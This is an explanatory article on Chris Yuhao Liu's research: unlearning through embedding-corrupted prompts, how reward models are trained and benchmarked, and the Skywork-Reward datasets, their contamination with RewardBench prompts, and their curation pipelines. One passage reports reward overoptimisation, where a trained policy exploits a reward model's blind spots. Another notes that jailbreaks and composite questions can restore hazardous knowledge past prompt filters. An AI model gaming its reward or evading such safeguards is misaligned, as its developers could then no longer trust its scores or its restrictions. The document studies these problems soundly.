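# Chris Yuhao Liu and the Skywork-Reward models

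## Chris Yuhao Liu's research, and how reward models are trained and tested

Chris Yuhao Liu is a computer scientist from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and first author of the reports on two series of openly released reward models, Skywork-Reward (2024) and Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025). A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt, and developers train it to give higher scores to answers people prefer. They then train chatbots to produce high-scoring answers, so mistakes in the reward model tend to end up in the chatbot.

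Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, put the models online for anyone to download. Skywork (2025) counted over 750,000 downloads of the first series and its datasets within nine months. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Skywork-Reward* that their data and techniques had directly improved many of the top models on RewardBench, then the best-known ranking of reward models. Both claims come from the models' developers, and downloads are a loose measure of use because one script can fetch the same file many times.

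### Career

According to his October 2023 CV, Liu earned a bachelor's degree at UC Santa Cruz in 2021 and a master's in 2023, then began a doctorate there that September with Yang Liu and Jeffrey Flanigan as advisers. His early projects examined basic questions about how neural networks learn. One of them used groups of classifiers to find and remove noisy training examples, which is similar in spirit to the data curation he later did for reward models.

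He did that later work at 2050 Research, Skywork AI's research group. DBLP's *Chris Yuhao Liu* page lists five papers he wrote with Skywork researchers between October 2024 and July 2025, including one on reasoning models and one on software engineering. ML Anthology lists Skywork-Reward-V2 as a paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

A Yang Liu also co-wrote the Skywork papers, but may not be the adviser. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a benchmark of professional computer work, credits two different people called Yang Liu. It also lists Chris Liu first among its data contributors and gives his affiliation as Santa Cruz. His Hugging Face profile still showed Skywork as his organisation in June 2026.

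### Embedding-corrupted prompts

Before the reward models, Liu worked mainly on unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this, but it costs far too much for a large model. Most researchers instead adjust the trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which often damages related knowledge. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered the prompt instead of the weights.

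In their method, a small classifier first estimates the probability that a prompt concerns the forbidden subject. The prompt goes through untouched unless that probability is above a threshold, in which case the system adds noise to the prompt's token embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts each piece of text before processing it. The unchanged model then answers a garbled question. Altering only the first number in each token's list was enough.

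The strength of the noise needs tuning, because the aim is to match a model that never saw the data. Call the strength s, and let d(s) be the gap between the garbled model's results and the results one would expect from that ideal model. On a four-option test the expected result is 25%, a random guess. Liu and colleagues measured d slightly above and slightly below the current strength, at s + μ and s − μ, and estimated the slope:

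slope ≈ [d(s + μ) − d(s − μ)] / 2μ

They then adjusted s slightly in the direction that lowered the objective, and repeated. This needs only the model's outputs, so it avoids computing gradients through billions of weights. For hazardous knowledge, they tuned s once, on a 7-billion-parameter model with 100 synthetic questions, and reused that value for every other model.

The paper rejects a plain refusal, though it would be simpler, because a model never trained on the subject would try to answer and get things wrong rather than give a stock refusal. The drawback is that a user whose harmless question triggers the classifier gets a bad answer with no sign that the system intervened.

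The main test measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and other knowledge with MMLU, a broad exam. The strongest competing method was RMU, which retrains a model so that its internal activations on hazardous text move toward a random direction.

| Model and method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
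| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.2% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 58.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 29.7% | 47.1% | 28.1% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, corrupted prompts | 24.7% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236B), original | 76.5% | 57.4% | 48.9% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236B), corrupted prompts | 23.2% | 27.0% | 23.8% | 74.7% |

The MMLU scores are unchanged because the classifier lets those questions through to the original model. The reported "nearly zero side effects" therefore measure how rarely the classifier flags a question it should let through. It also did well in a harder test, where the aim was to remove economics, law and physics while keeping econometrics, jurisprudence and mathematics. RMU cut the jurisprudence score from 74.1% to 37.0%, while corrupted prompts left it at 74.1%.

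Other experiments tested generated text. On TOFU, a dataset of invented authors, one variant of the method produced outputs that a statistical test could barely distinguish from those of a model trained without the chosen authors. On models fine-tuned to memorise BBC articles or the first Harry Potter book, the method brought the output's similarity to the original text close to that of a model without the fine-tuning. One competing method came slightly closer on Harry Potter but visibly reduced the model's general ability.

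The method leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who holds them can run the model without the classifier. It therefore protects very little if the model is openly downloadable, and it would be a strange way to meet a legal demand to erase someone's data. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to a company that keeps the weights and gives users access only through a chat window or a programming interface. They aim at "weak unlearning", which concerns only the model's outputs. They add that speed matters when a risk is discovered in a service with many users, and that the extra computation their method needs does not grow with the size of the model.

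That seems a fair answer for a hosted service, provided the classifier holds up against people trying to fool it. The paper counted jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safeguards, among its threats, and reported that extra training examples helped the classifier catch them. But *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-round Thinking* (2026) reports that attacks on unlearning methods that filter prompts can bring accuracy on hazardous knowledge back up from 25% to 67% by folding the forbidden question into a composite one. The 67% figure is a worst case for this class of methods, not a result for Liu's method.

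Changing the weights does not clearly solve the problem either. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve methods that do so in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*; they cite embedding-corrupted prompts but did not test them. Further training on the removed material restored much of the knowledge. In one 14-billion-parameter model treated with RMU, performance on the subject it was meant to forget rose from about 0.33 to 0.79. The objection that the knowledge is still in the model therefore partly applies to these methods too, though an attacker needs the weights and some effort to extract it.

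Their other finding, that multiple-choice accuracy can overstate forgetting, bears more directly on Liu's numbers. Fan and colleagues also had the models answer in free text and measured how often the reply contained the correct answer. The original model's replies did 70% of the time. Of two treated models that could no longer pick the right option, one fell to 2%, largely because it now produced gibberish, while the RMU model still gave the right content 16% of the time. Liu and colleagues judged hazardous knowledge by multiple choice, so their near-perfect 25% doesn't show what the model would write if asked an open question with a corrupted prompt. Their tests on invented authors and copyrighted text do not have this gap.

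Liu kept working on intercepting prompts. In *DRAGON*, on which Liu is an equal contributor, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that most unlearning methods rely on fine-tuning and often need examples of what the model should keep, which may not be available. (The classifier for corrupted prompts also learned from such examples.) DRAGON still starts with a detector, but instead of adding noise to a flagged prompt, it passes the prompt to a second model that supplies step-by-step reasoning instructions for handling it. This method also leaves the guarded model's weights unchanged.

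### From preference pairs to a score

Liu's next two first-author papers are about another way of shaping what a model writes, based on people's preferences. The data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected, either by a person or by another language model. Comparisons suit this purpose better than grades because two people who disagree about whether an answer deserves six or eight out of ten can still agree that it is better than another answer.

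To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, the backbone, and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that turns labels of the form "this one is better" into adjustments of that number. The standard rule goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from pairwise contests. It takes the difference between the two scores and converts it into a probability that the chosen answer wins:

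P(chosen wins) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the rejected answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were reversed, the probability would drop to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31.

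The size of the correction is also proportional to one minus the probability, so the reversed pair gets a weight of 0.73 and the correctly ordered one 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. This is sensible when the labels are right, but if the model correctly preferred one answer and the label wrongly favours the other, the mistaken label produces the larger correction. This problem is the basis for much of the argument for careful data curation in reward modelling.

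The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the loss at 0.31, so training never fixes a zero point, and a score of 15 does not mean "good" in any absolute sense. Two reward models can also spread their scores over quite different ranges. If one model scores an answer 15 and another model scores a different answer 3, the scores don't show which answer is better.

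Even scores from a single reward model are safest to compare between answers to the same prompt. In training, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a model could add the same bonus to every answer about cooking without being penalized.

### What the score is for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model under training, called the policy, writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, so they maximise the average of r − β·D, where r is the score, D measures the drift and β sets the strength of the penalty.

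The penalty is there because a reward model has only learned from a limited range of answers. A policy trained to score highly will produce answers outside that range that the reward model overrates, perhaps because they are long or sound confident. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

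Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the reward model's score. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no training, only N times the usual computation for generating an answer, so it is a convenient way to test a reward model. It is also a strict test, because one bad answer with an inflated score among sixteen is enough to spoil the result, even if the reward model would order most pairs correctly.

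### How the benchmarks keep score

RLHF runs are expensive, so researchers mostly judge reward models on fixed sets of labelled answers. Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released the first widely used set, RewardBench, in 2024. For each of its 2,985 preference pairs, the reward model scores both answers and earns a point if it gives the chosen one a higher score, by any margin. Random guessing would get 50%.

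The pairs fall into four categories. Chat (358 pairs) is mostly easy, with a good answer set against a clearly weaker one. Chat Hard (456) includes pairs in which the rejected answer reads well but does something other than what the prompt asked. In Safety (740), the preferred answers refuse dangerous requests but help with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Reasoning (1,431) sets correct mathematics and code against faulty versions.

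The headline score is the plain mean of the four category percentages, so each pair in a small category counts for more than a pair in a large one. One mistake in Chat lowers the score by about 0.07 points. Within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally, and one mistake on a coding pair lowers the score by about 0.013 points. A Chat pair therefore counts between five and six times as much as a coding pair, and a model's headline score can differ from the share of the 2,985 pairs it got right.

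When the second Skywork series came out in July 2025, Skywork claimed top rankings on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench. Saumya Malik and colleagues built its successor, RewardBench 2 (2025), largely from new prompts written by people, and made the task harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones. Evan Frick and colleagues published Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in 2024 to find out which tests that need little compute predict the results of real RLHF training. Half of PPE is built on people's votes, and the other half on answers that a program or an answer key can check.

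The other three also date from 2024: RMB, by Enyu Zhou and colleagues; RM-Bench, by Yantao Liu and colleagues; and JudgeBench, by Sijun Tan and colleagues. Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench for LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. JudgeBench can also test reward models by having them score both answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What counts as a correct result | Chance level |
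|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning | Chosen answer scores above rejected one | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality, exact instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, ties | Right answer scores above three wrong ones (the ties category has its own rule) | 25% outside ties |
| PPE Preference | Agreement with votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Answer the user preferred scores higher | 50% |
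| PPE Correctness | Knowledge, science, maths, coding, exact instructions | Correct answer scores above incorrect one | 50% |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of everyday request | Better answer beats one rival, or every rival in a list | 50% for pairs, lower for lists |
| RM-Bench | Small errors of content, and resistance to attractive style | Correct answer scores above incorrect one across differing styles | 50% |
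| JudgeBench | Difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | Correct answer scores above incorrect one | 50% |

RM-Bench includes a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, and a reward model that has learned to give higher scores to formatted answers can score below 50% on these.

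## Skywork-Reward in 2024: 80,000 preference pairs and the overlap with test prompts

For their first reward models, Liu and colleagues barely changed the training method and focused on choosing the data. They used only public preference pairs, and set out to show that a small, selected collection could train better reward models than other developers' mixtures of several hundred thousand pairs.

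### Choosing the pairs

Liu and colleagues started from seven datasets with about 378,000 pairs in total. HelpSteer2 contains answers that people rated for helpfulness, and the team took only the pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher rating. In OffsetBias, the rejected answers look well formed but contain specific errors, so that a reward model learns not to rely on length or polish. WildGuardMix contains harmful and harmless prompts, with answers that comply and answers that refuse. The other four datasets make up about 93% of the pool and come from Magpie, a synthetic collection.

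Magpie used language models to generate both the questions and the answers. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a model wrote a plausible user message and then five answers to it. ArmoRM, an earlier open reward model, scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of the two answers in each pair. This favours pairs in which both answers are good and ignores the gap between them, so a pair scored 0.20 and 0.10 ranks the same as one scored 0.16 and 0.14. They reported that the rule worked well in practice but did not claim it was the best.

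ArmoRM often rated answers from Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the four generating models, above answers from the two 70-billion-parameter models. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected the scores before using them. They subtracted 0.1 from every score in the 8B model's dataset (Magpie Air) and 0.05 from every score in the older 70B model's dataset (Magpie Pro, Llama 3), choosing the amounts by hand so that the stronger models' data would rank higher. They still relied on ArmoRM to compare answers from the same model, where a bias for or against that model cancels out.

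They then kept the top 30% of the math pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. Of the roughly 98,000 pairs in Magpie Air, 42 remained.

Liu and colleagues filtered the safety pairs differently. As in RewardBench's Safety category, the chosen answer in these pairs refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. An early reward model trained on the other datasets already ranked the ordinary pairs correctly, so they dropped those. Adding all of the adversarial pairs reduced general accuracy by more than it improved safety on an internal validation set, so they kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model already ranked correctly. According to Skywork's model card for the original 27-billion-parameter model, they used that model to select the pairs for both model sizes.

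The filter keeps only the pairs a model already gets right. The model learns little from them, but the filter should remove many wrongly labelled pairs, which produce large corrections in training. It also discards correctly labelled pairs that are merely difficult, because it has no way to separate them from the mislabelled ones.

| Source | Pairs kept | Who or what chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
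| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |
| Magpie Ultra (Llama 3.1 405B) | 27,785 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1 70B) | 29,682 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3 70B) | 2,030 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air (Llama 3 8B) | 42 | ArmoRM |
| Total | 81,973 | |

People labelled about 17% of the final set, and ArmoRM, another reward model, labelled 73%. "High-quality" here therefore mostly means that ArmoRM gave both answers good scores. Math questions from Magpie make up over a third of the set.

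### How much the filtering added

Liu and colleagues trained two reward models on this set, one from Google's Gemma 2 27B and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In September 2024 the 27B model ranked first on RewardBench with a score of 93.8, and the 8B model ranked third with 92.5. The 27B model beat Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which is more than twelve times its size, by 1.6 points.

For comparison, they trained the same two backbones on the unfiltered pool and on Preference 700K, an older mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight public sources.

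| Training data | 27B score | 8B score | 27B, Chat Hard only | 8B, Chat Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 88.1 | 86.9 | 71.7 | 67.3 |
| Seven sources, unfiltered (378,000 pairs) | 92.6 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 84.5 |
| Seven sources, filtered (82,000 pairs) | 93.8 | 92.5 | 91.4 | 87.3 |

Changing the sources raised the scores by 4.5 and 4.9 points, and then filtering, which discarded some Magpie pairs, added 1.2 and 0.7. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the sources, which is a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' summary, "quality over quantity".

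Nearly all of it was in Chat Hard, whose plausible but wrong answers resemble those in OffsetBias. That dataset may be the reason, though the comparison does not isolate its effect. If so, filtering helped partly by raising OffsetBias from about 2% of the data to 10%. The safety filter barely changed scores in the Safety category, which went from 91.9 to 92.0 for the 27B model and from 91.5 to 90.6 for the 8B model.

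The gain from filtering is also small enough for chance to matter. Treating RewardBench's pairs as a random sample gives a score near 93 a standard error of roughly half a point, before counting variation between training runs. Skywork trained a reward model on Preference 700K again for its 2025 report, with different settings, and it scored 85.6, compared with 86.9 for the 8B model in 2024. A control model trained on 82,000 random pairs from the same pool would have separated the effect of choosing pairs from the effect of having fewer of them.

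Still, filtering did not lower the average score. Both runs made two passes through their data, so training on the filtered set took less than a quarter as many steps.

The same 2025 experiments raise doubt about ranking the data by the strength of its generator. A reward model trained only on Magpie Air, which the 2024 filters almost eliminated, scored 87.8 on RewardBench. One trained only on Magpie Ultra, which supplied a third of the final set, scored 68.1. These scores don't refute the choice, since the best pairs in Ultra may be much better than the rest, but they show that a stronger generator doesn't guarantee better preference data.

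### Comparing loss functions

Liu and colleagues also tried seven alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss on the 27B model. In the table below, d stands for r_chosen − r_rejected and p for σ(d), the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. The letters m, γ, t and T are settings fixed before training.

| Loss | Formula | RewardBench | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log p | 93.8 | 95.8 |
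| Bradley-Terry with temperature | −log σ(d/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Focal | −(1 − p)^γ · log p | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2·max(p − 0.5, 0))^γ · log p | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Tempered log | (1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t) | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| Margin mean squared error | (d − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| Cross-entropy | −log σ(r_chosen) − log(1 − σ(r_rejected)) | 87.6 | 74.9 |

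They concluded that Bradley-Terry remained the best overall, but the top scores in this table are nearly tied. Focal loss, which gives extra weight to pairs that are difficult for the model, scored slightly higher than Bradley-Terry in Chat Hard and Reasoning and matched it in Safety. It scored 1.5 points lower in Chat, a difference of about five pairs out of 358.

In the temperature version, dividing d by T only changes the scale of the score, because a model that multiplies all its scores by T gets the same loss as before. Yet this version also scored 1.5 points lower in Chat and 0.7 points higher in Safety, so differences of that size can evidently come from the details of optimisation, without any change in what the loss rewards.

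The 6.2-point gap for cross-entropy, however, is far too large to be due to chance. Cross-entropy probably failed because preference pairs show only which answer is better, not whether either is good. The loss treats each answer separately, pushing every chosen answer's score above zero and every rejected answer's score below it. But a rejected answer to an easy prompt may be good, and better than the chosen answer to a hard one.

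### The overlap with RewardBench

While Liu and colleagues were writing up this work, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra might overlap with the benchmark's test prompts. Nathan Lambert published the evidence in an online note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. Lambert called the contamination unintentional and wrote, "I would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated."

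The suspected source of the overlap is Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that generated Magpie Ultra. Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained the model on some of these prompts. If so, the model could reproduce one from its training data when Magpie's method prompted it for a user message. The matches include long role-play requests that begin identically in both datasets, such as one for a generator of TikTok advertising keywords.

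Some of RewardBench's prompts come from an older test, LLMBar, which had taken them from popular training sets such as Alpaca, so the overlap could have arisen without Meta training on RewardBench itself. The exact origin of each prompt is still unknown.

Lambert's script flagged a match wherever two prompts shared a run of at least seven words. It found 673 matches on the benchmark's side. Grouping them by category shows how unevenly they fell:

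| RewardBench category | Pairs | Prompts with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 530 | 37% |

The Reasoning figure includes 297 coding prompts, but RewardBench repeats the same 164 programming problems in six languages. Each language has 44 to 53 matches, so the matches probably cover only about fifty distinct problems. The script also counted matches separately for each source of training data, so a benchmark prompt that matched two sources is counted twice in the total.

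Liu and colleagues removed the 4,957 flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the remaining pairs, about 77,000, as version 0.2. The original dataset became version 0.1. They also ran the script on two other widely used preference datasets.

| Dataset | Training prompts with a match | Benchmark prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |
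| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the flagged training prompts but reduced the number of matched benchmark prompts by only a third. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that some overlap probably remained in the other sources but thought it was likely harmless.

Some of the matches are surely spurious. In later work with a stricter threshold of thirteen words, Skywork found that about 23% of flagged examples shared only common phrases with the benchmarks. This kind of matching can also miss real overlap when a prompt is paraphrased, as Zhilin Wang (2025) pointed out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*.

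The RewardBench team added a warning flag to models they knew had been trained on the affected data. They later flagged more models, according to the edit history of Ai2's *reward-bench* leaderboard. In the model card for the retrained 27B model, Skywork recommends version 0.2 of both the data and the models for any work that uses RewardBench.

### Did the overlap raise the scores?

After retraining on version 0.2, the 27B model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the 8B model's from 92.5 to 93.1. Liu and colleagues argued that genuine contamination would normally have made the original scores higher, so the result cast doubt on the overlap's effect. The 27B model's Reasoning score lends this some support. Reasoning had by far the most overlap, so if the model had benefited from seeing those prompts, its score there should have fallen after retraining, but it rose from 96.1 to 98.1.

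But in the retraining, Liu and colleagues also used early stopping, ending training when results on a small held-out validation set stopped improving. That alone could account for half a point. Training on version 0.1 again with early stopping would have shown how much of the rise came from the removal. Each rise is also only about one standard error.

The matches left in version 0.2 are a smaller problem, because Liu and colleagues reported virtually identical results for models trained on data with those matches also removed.

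The overlap may also have had little effect because the script compared prompts, while a reward model learns from the answers. For a shared math problem, RewardBench pairs a human reference solution with a faulty one from a model, while the Magpie pair has two answers by Llama 3.1 405B, ranked by ArmoRM. Seeing the problem in training does not show which of RewardBench's two answers is right. The results for Preference 700K support this, since that dataset matched more benchmark prompts than Skywork's data but produced much lower scores.

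Liu and colleagues also suggested that many of the removed pairs may have conflicted with the preferences in RewardBench. If so, removing them would raise the score by bringing the training data closer to the benchmark's criteria for a good answer. They left this question for future work.

Other benchmarks give a partial check. If the overlap had inflated only the old RewardBench scores, the original models should do no better than the cleaned ones elsewhere, and perhaps worse. Skywork's 2025 report has results for all four models:

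| Benchmark | 27B, v0.1 | 27B, v0.2 | 8B, v0.1 | 8B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.8 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| PPE Preference | 60.3 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.1 | 61.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| RMB | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 66.6 |
| RM-Bench | 68.5 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 64.7 |
| JudgeBench | 65.2 | 66.5 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Average | 70.5 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 69.1 |

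After cleaning, the 27B model's average score rose and the 8B model's fell, so the claim that cleaning improves the models holds only for the larger one. The 8B model's decline comes entirely from RM-Bench, where it lost 7.1 points; its average over the other six benchmarks is unchanged. That loss may be an evaluation error, because the cleaned 8B model scored lower on RM-Bench's easy comparisons (70.5) than on the normal ones (74.2), whereas every other model in Skywork's breakdown did best on the easy ones.

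The RewardBench 2 row is the most relevant, because *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations, partly to avoid this kind of contamination. Both original models scored slightly higher on it than their cleaned versions, by 0.5 and 1.3 points. Those gaps are too small to show that the removed pairs were useful, but they give no sign that the original models had depended on familiar prompts. The data also seems to have helped other developers on RewardBench 2. VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* reported the Allen Institute's finding that Skywork data was "particularly helpful" for the benchmark's safety and staying-on-topic categories.

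On this evidence the shared prompts probably added little to the 2024 scores.

### The models Skywork held back

A dataset can fit a benchmark too closely without containing any of its prompts. Each time developers keep a data selection method because it raised the benchmark score, the data fits that benchmark's particular preferences a little more closely. Wang, who led the work on HelpSteer2 and on an Nvidia reward model that competed with Skywork's, found it hard to judge anyone's intentions but thought the episode showed that the Skywork team knew how to select existing data to do well on a popular benchmark.

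Liu and colleagues had run into the problem themselves. After releasing the first models, they inspected the data by hand, filtered it again with several language models and kept 66,000 pairs. The 27B model trained on these pairs scored 96.3, and the 8B model scored 94.9. Adding 20,000 pairs from the Magpie data they had earlier discarded raised the scores to 96.8 and 95.5.

The second round of selection added three points to each model's original score, well over twice the first round's gain over the unfiltered pool. The new score would have put the 27B model far ahead of every other model on the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues did not release either model because they wanted to test them further in their own RLHF training. They wrote that it was unclear whether the scores reflected overfitting or a reward signal that would train a better chatbot.

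## Skywork-Reward-V2 in 2025: people and language models labelling data together

In July 2025 Liu and eleven co-authors published the second series, Skywork-Reward-V2. In 2024 the team had mostly chosen among existing labels, but this time people and language models checked the labels and overruled bad ones, in a pool about a hundred times larger. The ICLR 2026 page lists the paper under another title, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

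Skywork hypothesized that poor data held open reward models back. Most public preference datasets covered a narrow range of requests, were labelled by a language model, or had little quality control, and the team doubted that better loss functions or architectures could make up for that. Several other groups had modified the 2024 27B model in those ways, but none of the variants the team tested beat the original's average score across seven benchmarks. The team concedes that this evidence comes from one family of models.

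Liu's team also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets. The best of these averaged 69.4, and a model trained on all the datasets together averaged slightly less, at 68.9.

### Where the pairs came from

The new collection, SynPref-40M, contains 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. The team first tried generating new answers to the prompts, but this cost too much at scale, so they kept the answers that came with the data. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and more than 95% of the pairs are in English. Requests for information make up 40% and coding another 33%.

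Before anyone judged a pair, language models wrote a short brief for it. The brief gave the type of task, whether the better answer was a matter of fact or taste, how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. When people checked 500 briefs, they agreed with the task type 96% of the time and with the fact-or-taste label 87% of the time.

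### Stage 1: eight rounds of looking for mistakes

The pipeline uses gold and silver labels. People verify the gold labels, which are mainly used to test the reward model. LLM judges produce the silver labels used to train it, after being shown human-labelled examples. The cleaned 2024 dataset supplied the first pairs for both.

Annotators assigning gold labels follow the brief and a written protocol. They must check facts with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it. They may consult chatbots but must make the decision themselves.

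Each of the eight rounds begins by training a reward model on the silver labels and testing it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, the model gives a probability p that the chosen answer wins, using the Bradley-Terry formula. That probability determines k, the number of similar pairs to fetch from the unverified pool:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

At p = 0.3 the model has picked the wrong answer, so the system fetches eight similar pairs. At p = 0.6 the model is right but unsure, and the system fetches four, since 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 is rounded up. At p = 0.95 it fetches one, since 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 is also rounded up. The number drops abruptly from eight at p = 0.50 to four at p = 0.51. The system judges similarity by the prompt and the brief, without directly comparing the two answers, so it finds more requests of the kind the model struggles with but not necessarily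 the same kind of mistake.

LLM judges then label the new pairs. A second search finds similar gold pairs, and up to eight go into the judge's prompt as worked examples. Each judge votes several times, and the system combines the votes within each model, then across models. It also shuffles the order of the two answers, so any bias towards the first should average out. The new silver labels join the training set for the next round. Stage 1 produced roughly a million pairs in all.

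### Stage 2: filtering by agreement

Labelling the remaining tens of millions of pairs this way would have cost too much, so the team used two reward models from Stage 1 to decide which pairs needed attention. One was the best model trained on silver labels, and the other was a "gold" model trained only on human-verified pairs.

A pair keeps its label if the best model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one by any margin. Otherwise, LLM judges decide the label, again using gold examples as a guide. A further check keeps pairs whose original label agrees with the gold model and with either the best model or the judges. About five million pairs passed that check without new labelling. In total, 26 million pairs remained.

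The other 14 million had another possible use. If a pair's label is wrong, swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns it into a good training example. Swapping is only worthwhile if most of the discarded labels really are wrong, though, because the pile may also contain near ties and good labels that the filter misjudged. Skywork therefore sampled pairs and asked people whether they agreed with the filter:

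| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B from 2024 | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork 27B from 2024 | 72% | 61% |
| Best Stage 1 model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The method relies mostly on the gold model. The 2024 models would have been poor guides for flipping labels, because people disagreed with about four in ten of their flips. Even with the combined filter, a 14% disagreement rate across the 26 million kept pairs would mean that people would dispute about 3.6 million labels, although some of that is ordinary disagreement between any two people.

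Skywork trained one of the eight released models, Llama-3.1-8B-40M, on flipped pairs as well, and recommends it only for research. In its limitations section, the team describes the benefit of the flipped data as purely empirical and says the pool may contain noisy judgements.

### The scores, and how much the backbone matters

All eight models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss and have at most 8 billion parameters. The table compares four of them with INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, and with the pipeline's LLM judges voting as a panel.

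| Benchmark | INF-ORM 70B | V2 Qwen3-1.7B | V2 Qwen3-8B | V2 Llama-3.1-8B | V2 Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Panel of LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | 64.2 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.4 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 78.1 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
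| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | 73.8 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

The main 8B model beats INF-ORM, a model almost nine times its size, by 12 points, and even the 1.7B model scores higher than INF-ORM on average. The 1.7B model scores lower on both versions of RewardBench, though. Most of its deficit on the second version comes from the ties category, where several answers are equally right. It scored 48.7 in that category, against 86.2 for INF-ORM.

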